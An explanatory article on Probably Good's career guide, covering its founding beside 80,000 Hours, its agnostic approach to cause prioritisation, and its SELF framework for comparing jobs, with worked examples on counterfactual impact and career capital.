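# Probably Good's career guide: its method for choosing impactful work and its reception

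## What the guide is, why it was written and how it is laid out

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. It completed its online career guide in May 2023 and revised it heavily in July 2025. The guide starts with the reader's values and ends with a plan for finding a job. The organisation also publishes career profiles, runs a job board and advises people one to one.

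Most of the guide's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Effective altruists disagree about which "cause areas" matter most, meaning broad problems to work on, such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety. Much of the disagreement is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to give great weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because such a loss would affect every later generation as well as people now alive. Someone who rejects that view, or who cares most about people who are ill or poor today, will probably favour different jobs. A careers adviser therefore has to take a side or find a way to advise people on both sides.

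### The gap beside 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, the best-known careers organisation in the movement, is a nonprofit named after the number of hours in a working life. It offers a free guide, a podcast, a job board and personal advice. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that 80,000 Hours measures a problem's scale by its effect on wellbeing, but in practice takes a longtermist perspective and judges scale by working out which issues matter most for future generations.

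The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo had spent several years giving career advice locally and thought many people were left without help. Omer had co-founded and run the startup Neowize. Sella headed Google's Flood Forecasting Initiative and taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University. Both had helped to found Effective Altruism Israel. When 80,000 Hours published a post about gaps in the careers field, the brothers got in touch to ask how a new organisation could fill some of them. On 6 November 2020 Probably Good announced its launch as a more generalist organisation, less committed to particular cause areas and open to people who did not fit 80,000 Hours' priorities. The founders called the two approaches complementary and said they would send people to 80,000 Hours or a specialist organisation when that was a better match.

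In a planning document on the project's expected impact, Probably Good wrote that 80,000 Hours served people interested in the long-run future and existential risk fairly well, and that a newer organisation, Animal Advocacy Careers, served those who wanted to work in animal advocacy. It said that people drawn to global poverty and health, wider animal welfare work, climate change, mental health or scientific research could find relatively little advice, and that most of it was shallow because no organisation concentrated on providing it. The founders also thought that existing advice suited a small group with particular situations and preferences, and was less useful to others, such as people in mid-career or those who could not move to another country.

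The brothers argued that, given how unsure anyone should be about moral questions, it was plausible that work on global health, climate change and existential risk all deserved support. They did not try to show that either of the first two mattered more than existential risk. Their argument is a reason to spread effort across causes, but it does not establish how much a second careers organisation would add. There was better evidence for that in the demand for careers advice. In its short-term plans, Probably Good noted that 80,000 Hours had received hundreds more requests for advice than it could handle in the previous year, and had a queue of several months without promoting the service. People also kept reading career profiles that 80,000 Hours had stopped updating, some of which carried a warning that they were out of date.

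The founders also hoped that advice open to different values would draw in people who disagreed with common views in effective altruism and give them time to reconsider. Careers advice is a common way into the movement. In its 2018 survey, more than half of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important to their getting involved. The brothers wrote that some people were not ready yet for "top priority paths", perhaps because they were attached to climate change or unwilling to move abroad, and thought that an easier first step might lead to a bigger one later. This aim is a little at odds with advising people on their own terms, and there was little evidence that the approach would work. The founders noted that local effective altruism groups, which do most of the movement's direct outreach, mostly take an open approach, and called this "at least suggestive". But the groups' choice of approach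 is very little evidence of whether newcomers go on to higher-impact work.

### Three founding principles

The announcement set out three core principles. The first, optimising for impact, applies to how the organisation is run as well as to its advice. The founders wanted to use evidence and careful analysis to find the careers that do the most good, rather than settle for "just doing good". They were open to different views about what counts as good, but not about whether doing more of it matters.

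Agnosticism is the second principle, and the one that most sets the project apart. Probably Good advises people within differing moral and empirical views, and where an unresolved question affects a recommendation, it tries to state which assumptions make a path promising. From the start, the founders did not intend to be agnostic where there is well-established empirical evidence or a consensus in the relevant professional or academic community. An adviser following the principle could therefore help both someone who gives animal suffering great weight and someone who gives it little, but would not treat the safety of a well-tested vaccine as a matter of opinion. Many questions fall between these two cases, and the founders listed how to define an agnostic worldview and keep it consistent among their most critical open questions.

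The third principle is an experimental approach. The brothers promised to criticise their own strategies, including those in the founding documents, and to change course if those strategies failed. This required measuring the organisation's effects carefully and openly. Serving a broad audience was also partly an experiment. The brothers hoped that offering some help in many areas would show them where demand was unmet, and they thought they might specialise afterwards. One possibility was to become a "router", which helps people with a first decision and then passes them on to experts in their field.

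### From a few chapters to a revised guide

The guide appeared in instalments. On 1 March 2021, Omer and Sella Nevo released its opening along with two career profiles, on nonprofit entrepreneurship and development economics (*Early Alpha Version of the Probably Good Website*, 2021). They wanted feedback, and joked that their minimal viable product was not even viable yet.

A beta version followed on 27 October 2021, with four more chapters of the guide and introductions to ten core concepts. Probably Good now considered the site useful enough to share widely, but still believed that the vast majority of people should start with 80,000 Hours. It recommended its own material as a first introduction only when there was a specific reason to hesitate about 80,000 Hours, such as an aversion to longtermism.

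On 24 July 2022, Probably Good announced two chapters on a method for comparing jobs that it named the SELF framework. The framework assesses a specific role by problem significance, method efficacy, role leverage and personal fit. The team did not claim it was original, and credited 80,000 Hours' research and other writing in effective altruism. They wanted a version that people new to those ideas could use. A week later, Probably Good added the chapter on method efficacy and a profile of global health and development as a cause area.

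On 16 May 2023, Probably Good announced in *Probably Good launches improved website & 1-on-1 advising* (2023) that the guide was complete. The team had restructured it to make it more accessible, and described it as an end-to-end guide to thinking about and pursuing an impactful career. When a reader asked how the organisation differed from 80,000 Hours, Omer Nevo replied that it often focused on different cause areas and wanted to reach people from a wider range of countries, worldviews and educational backgrounds. Nevo added that it was "a lot more uncertain about things", as its name was meant to suggest.

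The condensed version, which dates from 24 April 2024, is a series of seven articles that each take about five minutes to read. *New core career advice series from Probably Good!* (Probably Good, 2024) presented it as covering what someone with less than an hour to spend needs to know. The series covers topics including prioritising and exploring causes, comparing specific job opportunities, and taking a "scale-sensitive" approach to helping others, which means paying attention to how many individuals one's work helps and by how much.

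In 2025 Probably Good shifted its emphasis towards getting hired. On 27 March, Probably Good (2025) observed in *New guides on how to (actually) get a job* that many readers had decided what to do but were struggling to find an employer who would let them do it. The new guides covered choosing which roles to apply for, networking, and getting to an interview. Meanwhile, according to High Impact Engineers' *Career* page, 80,000 Hours had recently turned mostly to AI risk, though its older material still covers a wide range of causes. Probably Good took this shift to mean that there was now "an even greater need" for careers guidance that starts from principles.

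The current guide succeeded the 2023 text on 29 July 2025. Probably Good described it in *New guide for people interested in impactful careers* as a significantly revised version of the career guide. Its eight chapters cover, among other things, matching one's motivations to good opportunities, developing "career hypotheses" (provisional ideas about which path might suit), applying in a way that raises the odds of success, and working out what is going wrong in a job hunt. Readers can also sign up for a summary emailed in parts.

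### The three questions

BetterEvaluation's *Career guide*, a summary on a website about evaluation methods, divides Probably Good's guide into three sections, each of which answers a question.

| Question | What the section covers |
|---|---|
| What does it mean to make an impact? | The reader's values and motivations; the analysis of global problems and how to prioritise among them; the ways in which a career can contribute |
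| What does an impactful career look like? | The assessment of specific roles, including problem significance, role leverage and personal fit; career capital |
| How can you apply this to your life? | Finding and evaluating opportunities; setting goals; a structured way of deciding; reducing uncertainty and choosing next steps |

The second question covers the SELF chapters of 2022 and career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, connections and savings that let a person do more later. The guide includes written reflective exercises alongside its explanations.

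BetterEvaluation's summary is undated, but it probably describes the guide before the 2025 revision. It uses the vocabulary of the 2022 chapters and doesn't mention rejected applications or stalled job hunts, which are prominent in the new edition. The two versions still overlap a good deal. Both discuss motivations, and answering the first two questions naturally leads to a career hypothesis. The largest change is in the practical advice. The older guide took readers as far as a decision and some next steps, while the new one also helps them when employers keep rejecting them.

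The guide asks readers to settle what they value and which problems seem most pressing before they look at any particular vacancy, so that they have something to judge the vacancy by. This order also suits an organisation that would rather not give a ranking. Asked in 2024 what distinguished its advice from that of 80,000 Hours, Probably Good answered that the two shared a goal and differed mostly in emphasis and approach. It said it gave relatively more weight to moral uncertainty and to doubts about the evidence, and so concentrated more on information and tools for making a decision than on final conclusions. This approach leaves more of the work to the reader.

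### Which version to read

The short series takes about 35 minutes and suits someone who wants to do good but has never thought strategically about a career. It introduces the main ideas, so it is also a good choice to send to a curious friend. Anyone facing a real decision, such as a choice of degree, a job offer or a change of field, has reason to read the full guide. Probably Good wrote the 2025 edition for people at all stages, from those with no idea of their path to those who know it well but keep getting turned down. People who keep getting turned down could start with the chapters on applications and obstacles.

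Probably Good said in 2024 that it tended to send people who already strongly endorse longtermism to 80,000 Hours, where they would mostly find what they needed. This was especially true of those who accept 80,000 Hours' list of top priority paths. Probably Good said it supported work on the same problems, but that 80,000 Hours had specialised in them more.

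## Choosing which problems to work on

According to BetterEvaluation, readers of the guide first work out what they care about, then use that to compare the world's problems. Motivation matters because few people do good work for long on a problem that doesn't interest them.

"Values" here means answers to fairly concrete questions. Does a chicken's suffering count, and how much compared with a child's? Do people born 300 years from now matter as much as people alive today? Is it better to do a modest amount of good almost for certain, or to take a small chance of doing a vast amount? 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its 2026 careers guide, illustrates the question about future people with a story in which someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it. Most people think the act would be just as bad if the child came by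 in 100 years. A reader can agree and still doubt that anyone today can do much for people so far in the future. That doubt is about facts and could change with evidence, so it is worth writing down separately from values.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually compare problems by three criteria. Scale is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little others are doing about it. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how many people and resources already go to it, and whether there is a good reason why markets or governments are not making progress. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much progress extra work would bring. Judging it means asking whether effective methods already exist and how strong the evidence for them is.

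Multiplying the tests together gives an estimate of the good an extra person does. It equals the value of solving the whole problem, times the share of it that a given increase in effort would solve, times the increase that one person represents. Suppose solving problem A would be worth 1,000 units of good and 100 people work on it, while solving problem B would be worth 5,000 units and 10,000 people work on it. Suppose also that doubling the workforce would solve a tenth of either problem. One more person on A adds 1% to the effort and does about one unit of good. One more on B adds 0.01% and does about 0.05 units. A newcomer therefore does 20 times as much good on A, even though B is five times bigger.

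Neglect counts in a problem's favour because the first people to work on it tend to take the best opportunities, though there are exceptions. Jason Crawford (2024), who writes about the history of progress, objected that everyone in a busy field may be taking the wrong approach, and that things often seem impossible until somebody solves them. He also found the framework impersonal, and so better suited to managing a portfolio than to choosing a career. 80,000 Hours warns that using the tests informally can lead to double counting. For example, a reader might mark climate change down once because many people work on it and again because the easy gains are gone, even though they are gone in large part because so many people work on it.

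Probably Good applies the same tests in its overviews of causes. In *Probably Good's Quick takes*, Probably Good (2026) described farmed animal welfare as highly neglected despite its enormous scale, and pointed to approaches that already reduce suffering. It was less positive about broad societal improvements, a cause that includes public institutions, scientific research, misinformation and societal values. In *Driving change through broad societal improvements*, Probably Good (2025) expected this area to be, on average, less tractable and less neglected than most, and thought it most relevant to people with strong personal fit and a high tolerance for uncertainty. The organisation thus compares causes despite its agnosticism. An adviser can give anybody a view on neglectedness and tractability because they are largely matters of fact, but scale is harder to settle for everyone because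 it depends on who counts morally.

### One set of facts, three readers

The figures below come from 80,000 Hours' guide and its current list of problems. People with very different values could accept all of them.

| Problem | Size | Present effort | What extra effort buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaply preventable disease in poorer countries | About 10 million deaths a year | Under $200 billion a year in overseas aid of every kind | A child's life for about $3,000 |
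| Factory farming | About a trillion animals a year | About $400 million a year from philanthropists | About a billion hens out of cages, for a campaign costing $85 million |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | Possibly everyone alive, and all later generations | About 1,000 researchers and $1 billion a year | Unknown; one percentage point off the risk of extinction equals about 80 million present lives |

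A reader who gives priority to people alive now will probably start with global health. Britain's health service and many American agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, so saving one for $3,000 is remarkably cheap. Probably Good has a profile of global health and development, published alongside one on civil service careers in low- and middle-income countries, as well as overviews of mental health and economic growth. Choosing between these areas depends partly on what evidence the reader requires. Somebody who wants proof from trials will lean towards vaccines or malaria nets. Those who think that growth eventually does more for the poor have to accept that its causes are much harder to identify.

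Someone who cares about people alive today could still choose to work on existential risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* argues that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within one's lifetime, and a 0.1% chance from engineered or natural disease, would be enough to justify the work without any appeal to future generations. But these probabilities measure only the scale of the problem. At $3,000 a life, $1 billion would save about 330,000 people, if the cost per life stayed the same. To match that, $1 billion of safety work would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about one in 24,000. Nobody could observe so small a change, so a reader who wants to see results has a fair reason to stay with malaria work.

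For a reader who gives great weight to animal suffering, the campaign for cage-free eggs is a good place to start. It cost about 8.5 cents per hen, so the money needed to save one child's life would have moved some 35,000 hens out of cages. The campaign did more good for the same money if sparing a hen the cage is worth more than one 35,000th of saving a child. Someone who thinks hens feel very little will value it at less than that. The estimate uses past averages, and later campaigns may cost more if the companies easiest to persuade have already agreed. Probably Good's February 2026 article on farmed animals also covers fish, crustaceans and insects. These animals are much more numerous, but the case for helping them relies more heavily on the assumption that they can suffer. In announcing the article, Probably Good called farmed animal welfare "one of the most important cause areas out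 there". It did not add that this depends on animals counting for a good deal, which an agnostic adviser ought to state.

Counting future generations also changes which problems seem most important. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. If only people alive at the time count, the second is about 1% worse. It is far worse if everyone who might have lived afterwards counts too, because 100 million years, at one generation a century, would hold a million generations. A reader who accepts this will look first at AI and engineered pandemics. Probably Good has several pages about AI and an overview of biosecurity. Putting these risks first also depends on some factual assumptions, chiefly that humanity could last that long and that work done now can change its chances. Probably Good tends to send readers who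 already firmly hold this view to 80,000 Hours.

How high climate change ranks among problems can depend on whom someone most wants to help. 80,000 Hours expects it to be hugely destructive, especially for the poorest, but thinks it is unlikely to end civilisation. Growth of 2.5% a year would make people about six times richer in 75 years, and even if warming cut output by a pessimistic 30%, they would be 4.2 times richer. A longtermist may therefore rank climate change below engineered pandemics, on which philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year, compared with $6–10 billion on climate. These averages will not reassure someone whose concern is the poorest, because global output can keep rising while harvests fail near the equator.

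It makes sense to end this stage with a short list of perhaps two to four problems, because the best available job may not address the top one. Noting the assumption that put each problem on the list, such as "hens suffer a good deal" or "AI may match people within ten years", helps the reader see which to reconsider if an assumption later looks wrong.

### How the coverage grew

Probably Good published a profile of global health and development in 2022 and added a section on climate change on 27 November 2023. Its largest expansion came on 3 April 2025, when it announced overviews of biosecurity, mental health and economic growth, an introduction to AI safety, and a profile of opportunities in AI safety and governance. The team had meant to release the article on broad societal improvements at the same time, but found it tricky to get right and published it on 30 April. Probably Good added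 the farmed animal article on 24 February 2026 and an article on the wider challenges of advanced AI on 26 May.

The site now has some material on each cause that its founders had thought had too little careers advice. With the additions on AI and biosecurity, undecided readers can compare the whole range of causes in one place.

### What the AI pages recommend

The 2025 profile treats AI safety and AI governance as careers worth considering. The May 2026 article goes beyond these fields to problems that could remain even if AI systems did what their makers wanted. Probably Good wrote that systems matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade", and that society does not yet seem prepared for much of what they might bring.

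One concern is that a sudden acceleration of science would leave little time to examine each new technology before the next arrives. Probably Good compares new technologies to balls drawn from an urn. Most are helpful, a few are very dangerous, and nobody can tell which until the ball is out. A sudden acceleration would be like tipping the urn over. The article also covers how relying on AI for information affects people's beliefs, the danger that governments or groups could use AI to entrench their power and values, and whether AI systems might be sentient. It explains why now may be a particularly important time to think about AI sentience.

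Much of this comes from Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies the effects of AI on society. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for preparing for a wider range of challenges and opportunities than alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The paper opposes the view that everything depends on alignment because humanity would lose power for good if it failed and AI would solve the other problems if it succeeded. For someone choosing a career, the paper's position adds policy, institutions and ethics to technical research as areas to consider.

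Probably Good treats the matter as urgent but presents it as one option among many. It addressed the article to people who might want to explore these challenges in their careers, and ended the announcement by pointing to its other cause areas.

### The comparison with 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours draws a stronger conclusion from a similar forecast. In April 2025, it decided to focus on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. That June, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added more problems that AGI could create or worsen, with AI-enabled power grabs near the top. Its 2026 guide ranks three problems almost equally at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming,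 wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower.

The organisation says this order depends on the belief that AGI may come soon and transform the world, a focus on catastrophic risks, concern for all future generations, and a willingness to work where results are very uncertain. Without these, it says, factory farming and global health would rise, and if animals did not count either, global health might come first. If a reader cared only about people alive today but expected transformative AGI by 2030, AI and pandemics could plausibly stay at the top. So when someone expects AGI to arrive can matter as much as their view of future generations.

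This is close to what Probably Good means by stating assumptions. In 2024, Probably Good explained that it put tools ahead of conclusions because of its uncertainty and because of "worldview diversification", which means spreading effort across several outlooks instead of committing to one. It did not dispute 80,000 Hours' reasoning. 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. It suggests Probably Good to readers who want to work on a wider set of issues, and someone interested in malaria or farmed fish has good reason to follow that suggestion.

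### Should a careers adviser rank causes?

The case for ranking problems rests on how much they differ. 80,000 Hours estimates that work on the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as typical work on social problems in the United States, because money goes about 20 times as far among people who are 20 times poorer, and picking the best programmes multiplies the good done by another five. It thinks work on AI risk is plausibly another 100 times better. If these estimates are even roughly right, an adviser who lets a willing reader end up in a less pressing cause loses nearly all the good that reader could have done. 80,000 Hours adds that people who refuse to compare problems still prioritise, but "without thinking much about it".

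The estimate for AI is much less secure than the one for health, which at least rests on incomes and measured results. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours in 2016 rated AI risk over a thousand times above health in developing countries under its baseline assumptions, and provided a quiz for readers who wanted to change them. It later dropped numerical weightings from its list. In a reply in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the organisation explained that the rough calculations had not really driven its views and implied more precision than they had.

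Uncertainty alone is not enough to reject the ranking. Someone who gives a thousandfold difference between problems only a one-in-ten chance still gets an average difference of at least a hundredfold, so anyone who goes by averages should still choose the top problem. Readers can reject this conclusion if they would rather not bet a career on the less likely case. They can also reject it if the disagreement is about who matters, because there is no agreed unit for averaging a hen's suffering against the lives of people not yet born.

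Whether a site does more good by ranking problems or by offering a wider range of them depends on how many readers it persuades, as well as on how pressing the problems are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of site has 100 visitors. The site with a ranking persuades two to work on its top problem and doesn't influence the others, while the site with a wider range helps 30 into good jobs on other problems. If the top problem is 100 times as pressing as the rest, the ranking does more good, by 200 to 30. If it is ten times as pressing, the wider range does more, by 30 to 20. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this point. It says that a better fit may give someone 100 times the impact, enough to make a less pressing problem the better choice, and it advises people who have tried and failed to get motivated by a problem to work on another.

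A ranking of problems is therefore most useful to people who share the values behind it and could see themselves doing the work, while an unranked list is better for people who have different values or are firmly attached to a cause. Readers with no settled view are harder to help, because they may pick whatever sounds familiar from the list. The guide covers values and problems before jobs, but this order helps them avoid that mistake only if they do the exercises.

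## Comparing jobs by impact, fit, career capital and uncertainty

Choosing a job requires comparing specific roles as well as problems, because two jobs on the same problem can differ widely in how much good they do, and a strong job on someone's third-ranked problem may be better than a weak one on their first. Probably Good's tool for comparing roles is the SELF framework. *New workshops on how to have a more impactful career* (Probably Good, 2025) announced a session where people weighing different paths apply it to their own options.

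### The four factors

SELF's four factors are almost the same as those in the *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022). The questions below follow 80,000 Hours' *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?*, which groups method and leverage as the "opportunity".

| Factor | What it measures | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Problem significance | How much good extra work on the problem does | How large is the problem? How neglected? How solvable? |
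| Method efficacy | How well the employer's approach works | How effective is it compared with other approaches to the same problem? |
| Role leverage | The resources the role directs towards that approach | How much money, labour or attention would this job bring to it? |
| Personal fit | How well this person would do the job, and for how long | Am I likely to excel? Does it suit my strengths? Will I stay motivated? |

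80,000 Hours gives the example of a software engineer at a green energy company. The problem is climate change, and the method is to replace current energy sources with green ones. The engineer has leverage because the company develops energy sources that other people can then invest in. Fit is how well the engineer does the job over the long term.

Leverage includes a person's own labour as well as the money and people they influence. An advocate who persuades two people to start working on a problem has twice the leverage of one who persuades a single, equally skilled person. Support staff can also have high leverage. The researchers who ran the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments may have saved over a million lives, and 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* concludes that their secretary probably did more good than most people ever will.

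Efficacy is hardest to judge when a method might fail completely. In its 2022 guide, 80,000 Hours favours methods that could be among the best in their field, even if they have a good chance of failing, so it often favours research, policy or movement building. A method with a one-in-ten chance of scoring 50, and no effect otherwise, scores 5 on average, which is more than a method that reliably scores 3. Someone who chooses the riskier method has to accept that their work will probably achieve nothing, and people with the same values can reasonably differ about whether to accept that.

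### Why the factors multiply

The framework combines the factors by multiplication:

Potential impact = problem significance × method efficacy × role leverage × personal fit

80,000 Hours also multiplies the factors in its own version, and defines them so that the multiplication works. Significance is the good that a unit of resources does in a typical programme on the problem. Efficacy is how many times better the chosen method is than a typical one, leverage is the amount of resources that people in the role usually direct, and fit compares the person's contribution with the average in that line of work. Suppose typical programmes do one unit of good per $1,000, the method is twice as good as a typical one, people in the role direct $500,000 a year, and the person does the job 1.2 times as well as average. That person would do 500 × 2 × 1.2 = 1,200 units of good a year. Few people can estimate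 these numbers, and 80,000 Hours treats the factors as rough rules of thumb that partly overlap.

Because the factors are multiplied, one very low factor also nearly cancels the rest. A gifted manager with a large budget does almost no good if the programme doesn't work, and an excellent programme gains little from someone who hates the job and leaves after a month.

The older formula from 80,000 Hours, which dates from 2015, has a different structure. 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* scores role impact, career capital, supportive conditions (such as good colleagues and manageable hours) and personal fit. As *Career framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains, the first three add together and fit multiplies their total:

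(Role impact + career capital + supportive conditions) × personal fit

A consultancy job that helps nobody directly can still score well on this formula because of the skills and savings it brings. It scores zero under SELF, which counts only the good that someone does while they hold the job. Anyone using SELF therefore has to consider career capital and their own satisfaction separately.

### A worked comparison

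Suppose someone has two job offers, one as a junior researcher at a think tank that works on preventing pandemics and one managing deliveries for a vaccination charity. The scores here are invented. The last two columns show how much one score would have to change, with the others fixed, to put the research job ahead.

| Factor | Research job | Vaccine job | Research leads if its score is above | Or if the vaccine score is below |
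|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 10 | 4 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Leverage | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Fit | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Product | 20 | 36 | | |

The vaccine job's product is 1.8 times the research job's, even though its problem is less than half as significant. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would put the research job ahead, 14 to 10.5, but that result depends on the units. If significance ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the vaccine job would lead the sum, 6.9 to 5. Changing a factor's units multiplies both products by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.

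The order flips if preventing pandemics is more than 1.8 times as significant as assumed. Whether that is worth investigating depends on how likely it is. If a month of reading could raise the score from 10 to 12 at most, it would not change the decision. But suppose the applicant doesn't know whether junior researchers at the think tank ever brief ministers. If they do, the job's leverage might be 3 and its product 60. A phone call to a former employee could settle this, and it should come before the reading because the most useful things to find out are those that are uncertain and could change the choice.

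Often the biggest uncertainty is whether either employer would make an offer. *How to make career decisions and have impact* points out that people can spend hours debating two jobs when they should probably apply for both and compare any offers they get.

### Judging fit and showing it

80,000 Hours suggests starting an estimate of fit from the base rate, which is how often people succeed in that line of work. This guards against judging a career by its most successful members. The person then considers predictors of success, their performance in similar work, whether they could keep going through a year or two of failure, and whether the job uses their most valuable skills. If one in five entrants to a field gets a permanent post, someone with an excellent record in similar research might put their own chance at two in five.

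People can learn most of what they need to know about a role's impact before they take it, but they keep learning about their fit for years. 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework* notes that people commonly narrow their options to those that look good on the other factors and then concentrate on fit. So there is good reason not to rule out a job because of a low first guess at fit if the work is easy to try.

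Employers also have to judge fit, with far less information than applicants have. On 26 November 2025, Probably Good published *Fit is a crucial (and often overlooked) aspect to landing jobs*, which argues that getting hired depends less on being generally impressive than on matching a particular role. It gives the example of an entry-level operations job at a startup. A recent graduate who did well in a three-month internship at a similar company is a better fit than a director with 20 years' experience of leading teams in large corporations, because the employer would wonder whether the director wants to do basic work, would accept the salary or would soon leave.

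The article advises applicants to show aptitude, a match with the team's culture, and specific excitement about the role. It also recommends explaining an unusual career path directly and addressing obvious concerns before the employer raises them. As a rule of thumb, an application has about five seconds to catch a hiring manager's attention, 30 seconds to be taken seriously and two minutes to earn a place in the next round. Probably Good advises against applying when someone can't meet a firm requirement, such as permission to work in the country, because sending more hopeless applications doesn't improve the odds.

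This advice is about the chance of getting a job, which SELF leaves out. Multiplying the vaccine job's 36 by a one-in-three chance of an offer gives 12, which is less than the research job's 20 if that offer is certain. This adjustment matters only when applying for one job means giving up the other, because otherwise the applicant can try for both.

### Who would do the job otherwise

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a role and what would have happened otherwise. Christians for Impact's *Counterfactual Impact* (2024), adapted from Probably Good's page on the subject, gives the example of a soup kitchen that picks a volunteer arbitrarily from a large group of applicants. The volunteer helps feed dozens of people, but any other applicant would have done the same, so the volunteer's counterfactual impact may be zero.

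Gregory Lewis, a medical doctor, estimated that the average doctor saves about 90 lives over a career, counting the direct benefits to patients. Lewis put the figure closer to 25 after accounting for factors such as how many doctors the country already has. The figure is lower because if a hospital had one fewer doctor, the others would take over the most urgent cases.

The same reasoning applies to the two job offers. A fit score of 1 means average performance, so an average candidate would produce 24 units of good in the vaccine job and 20 in the research job. If each employer would otherwise hire such a candidate, our applicant adds 12 by taking the vaccine job and nothing by taking the research job. But the candidate who is turned down will find other work, and if that work does 10 units of good, the applicant's contribution rises to 22 in the vaccine job and 10 in the research job. An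 employer may also have no acceptable second candidate. According to Probably Good's article on fit, many hiring managers would rather hire nobody than someone who suits the role badly.

Replaceability is therefore a reason to look for jobs where one would do much better than the next candidate, but a weak reason to dismiss a useful job that other people want. 80,000 Hours seems to have moved toward this view, since its page on counterfactuals recommends an article titled "Replaceability isn't as important as we've suggested".

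A fundraiser's impact also depends on how the money would otherwise have been used. Christians for Impact describes a charity that raises $1 million and saves ten lives with it. If a fundraiser's excellent pitch drew the money away from a charity that would have saved hundreds, the fundraiser did more harm than good. Someone scoring a fundraising job's leverage should therefore count only money that would otherwise have done less good.

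### Where the scores mislead

Neglectedness is easy to count twice. Someone might rate a problem as more significant because few people work on it, then rate the role's leverage higher because few others do the job. If each adjustment doubles a score, the job is rated four times better because of one fact. Fit can also be counted twice, because 80,000 Hours includes it in its framework for comparing problems. Anyone who uses a score from that framework should check whether it already allows for fit. The same can happen with replaceability, since 80,000 Hours says that leverage should already be relative to what would happen if the person turned the job down.

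The products also look more exact than they are. If each of the four scores could be 1.5 times too high or too low, a product could be wrong by a factor of about five, so a lead of 1.8 is small by comparison. For risky options, 80,000 Hours suggests scoring each factor twice, for the best and worst realistic cases. Varying one or two factors at a time is better than multiplying four worst cases together, because all four are unlikely to happen at once. Scoring everything from one to five causes a different error, because the best problem can then count for at most five times as much as the worst, even if the real difference is a hundredfold.

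Scores that start at zero can't represent jobs that do harm. If the work has an efficacy of −1, a significance of 10, a leverage of 2 and a fit of 1.5, these multiply to −30, so the person's talent and influence make the damage worse. 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend jobs that seem seriously wrong by ordinary moral standards, even when the sums appear to favour them, largely because taking such jobs rarely works out well. People may be tempted to excuse a harmful job because somebody else would take it. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* considers direct harm as well as replaceability, and rules out running a tobacco company even for a lot of money. It makes sense to remove harmful jobs from the list before scoring the rest.

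### Career capital

A job also adds to a person's career capital, which affects what they can do next. Christians for Impact's *Career Capital* (2024), also an adaptation of Probably Good's material, notes that credentials can create more opportunities than the skills they certify. Savings let people accept a low salary, study for longer or start an organisation. 80,000 Hours recommends saving enough to live on for at least six months, and says that 12 to 18 months' worth gives people the freedom to make a major career change.

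Building career capital can mean doing less good now. Suppose someone can start immediately in a job that does 10 units of good a year, or 100 over ten years. They could instead spend two years in a job that does 5 units a year but teaches them more, then do 12 a year for the remaining eight. That comes to 106, slightly more than starting immediately. They would break even at 11.25 a year, which adds 90 units over eight years to the first 10.

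Whether the training is worthwhile depends heavily on how many years remain. Over 30 years, the same choice gives 300 without the training and 346 with it, and the training would break even at a later rate of about 10.4. Over five years, it gives 50 without the training and 46 with it. Career capital is therefore worth most to people near the start of their careers, who also tend to give up little by waiting. 80,000 Hours' *How to assess the impact of a career* says that most careers peak only after around 20 years, and that people have more impact managing a charity than working there as an intern. People who are close to retirement, or who think the crucial decisions about their chosen problem will come within five years, have much less reason to wait.

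If the training doesn't help and the person does 10 units a year afterwards instead of 12, the ten-year total is only 90. The training is therefore worth it on average only if the chance of reaching 12 units a year is above 62.5%. People who recommend building career capital first rarely do this calculation. It shows that a vague hope of being more useful later is not enough to justify the delay.

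But building career capital often means giving up less immediate impact than people expect. When it launched a series on building skills, 80,000 Hours said that many of its readers underrated career capital, and that good ways of building it often involve working directly on a pressing problem. If the two years of training did 8 units of good a year instead of 5, the total would rise to 112 and the break-even rate would fall to 10.5.

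Career capital can be flexible or specialised. A mathematics degree or a few years at a well-known company is useful in many fields, while expertise in synthetic biology for pandemic preparedness is useful mainly to someone who has decided to work on that problem. Christians for Impact recommends flexible career capital to people who are unsure of their direction. In the example, managing vaccine deliveries would probably teach skills that many charities need, while the research job would bring more specialised knowledge and contacts. This difference increases the vaccine job's lead for an undecided applicant and reduces it for one committed to preventing pandemics.

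### From comparison to plan

Planning begins with listing more options than the two or three that first come to mind. The SELF factors can help produce this list. Starting from the vaccine job, someone could look for the same work on a more significant problem, a charity with a better programme, a post with a larger budget, or a role that makes more use of their strengths. Moving to a charity whose programme scored 4 for efficacy instead of 3 would raise the product from 36 to 48 without a change of profession.

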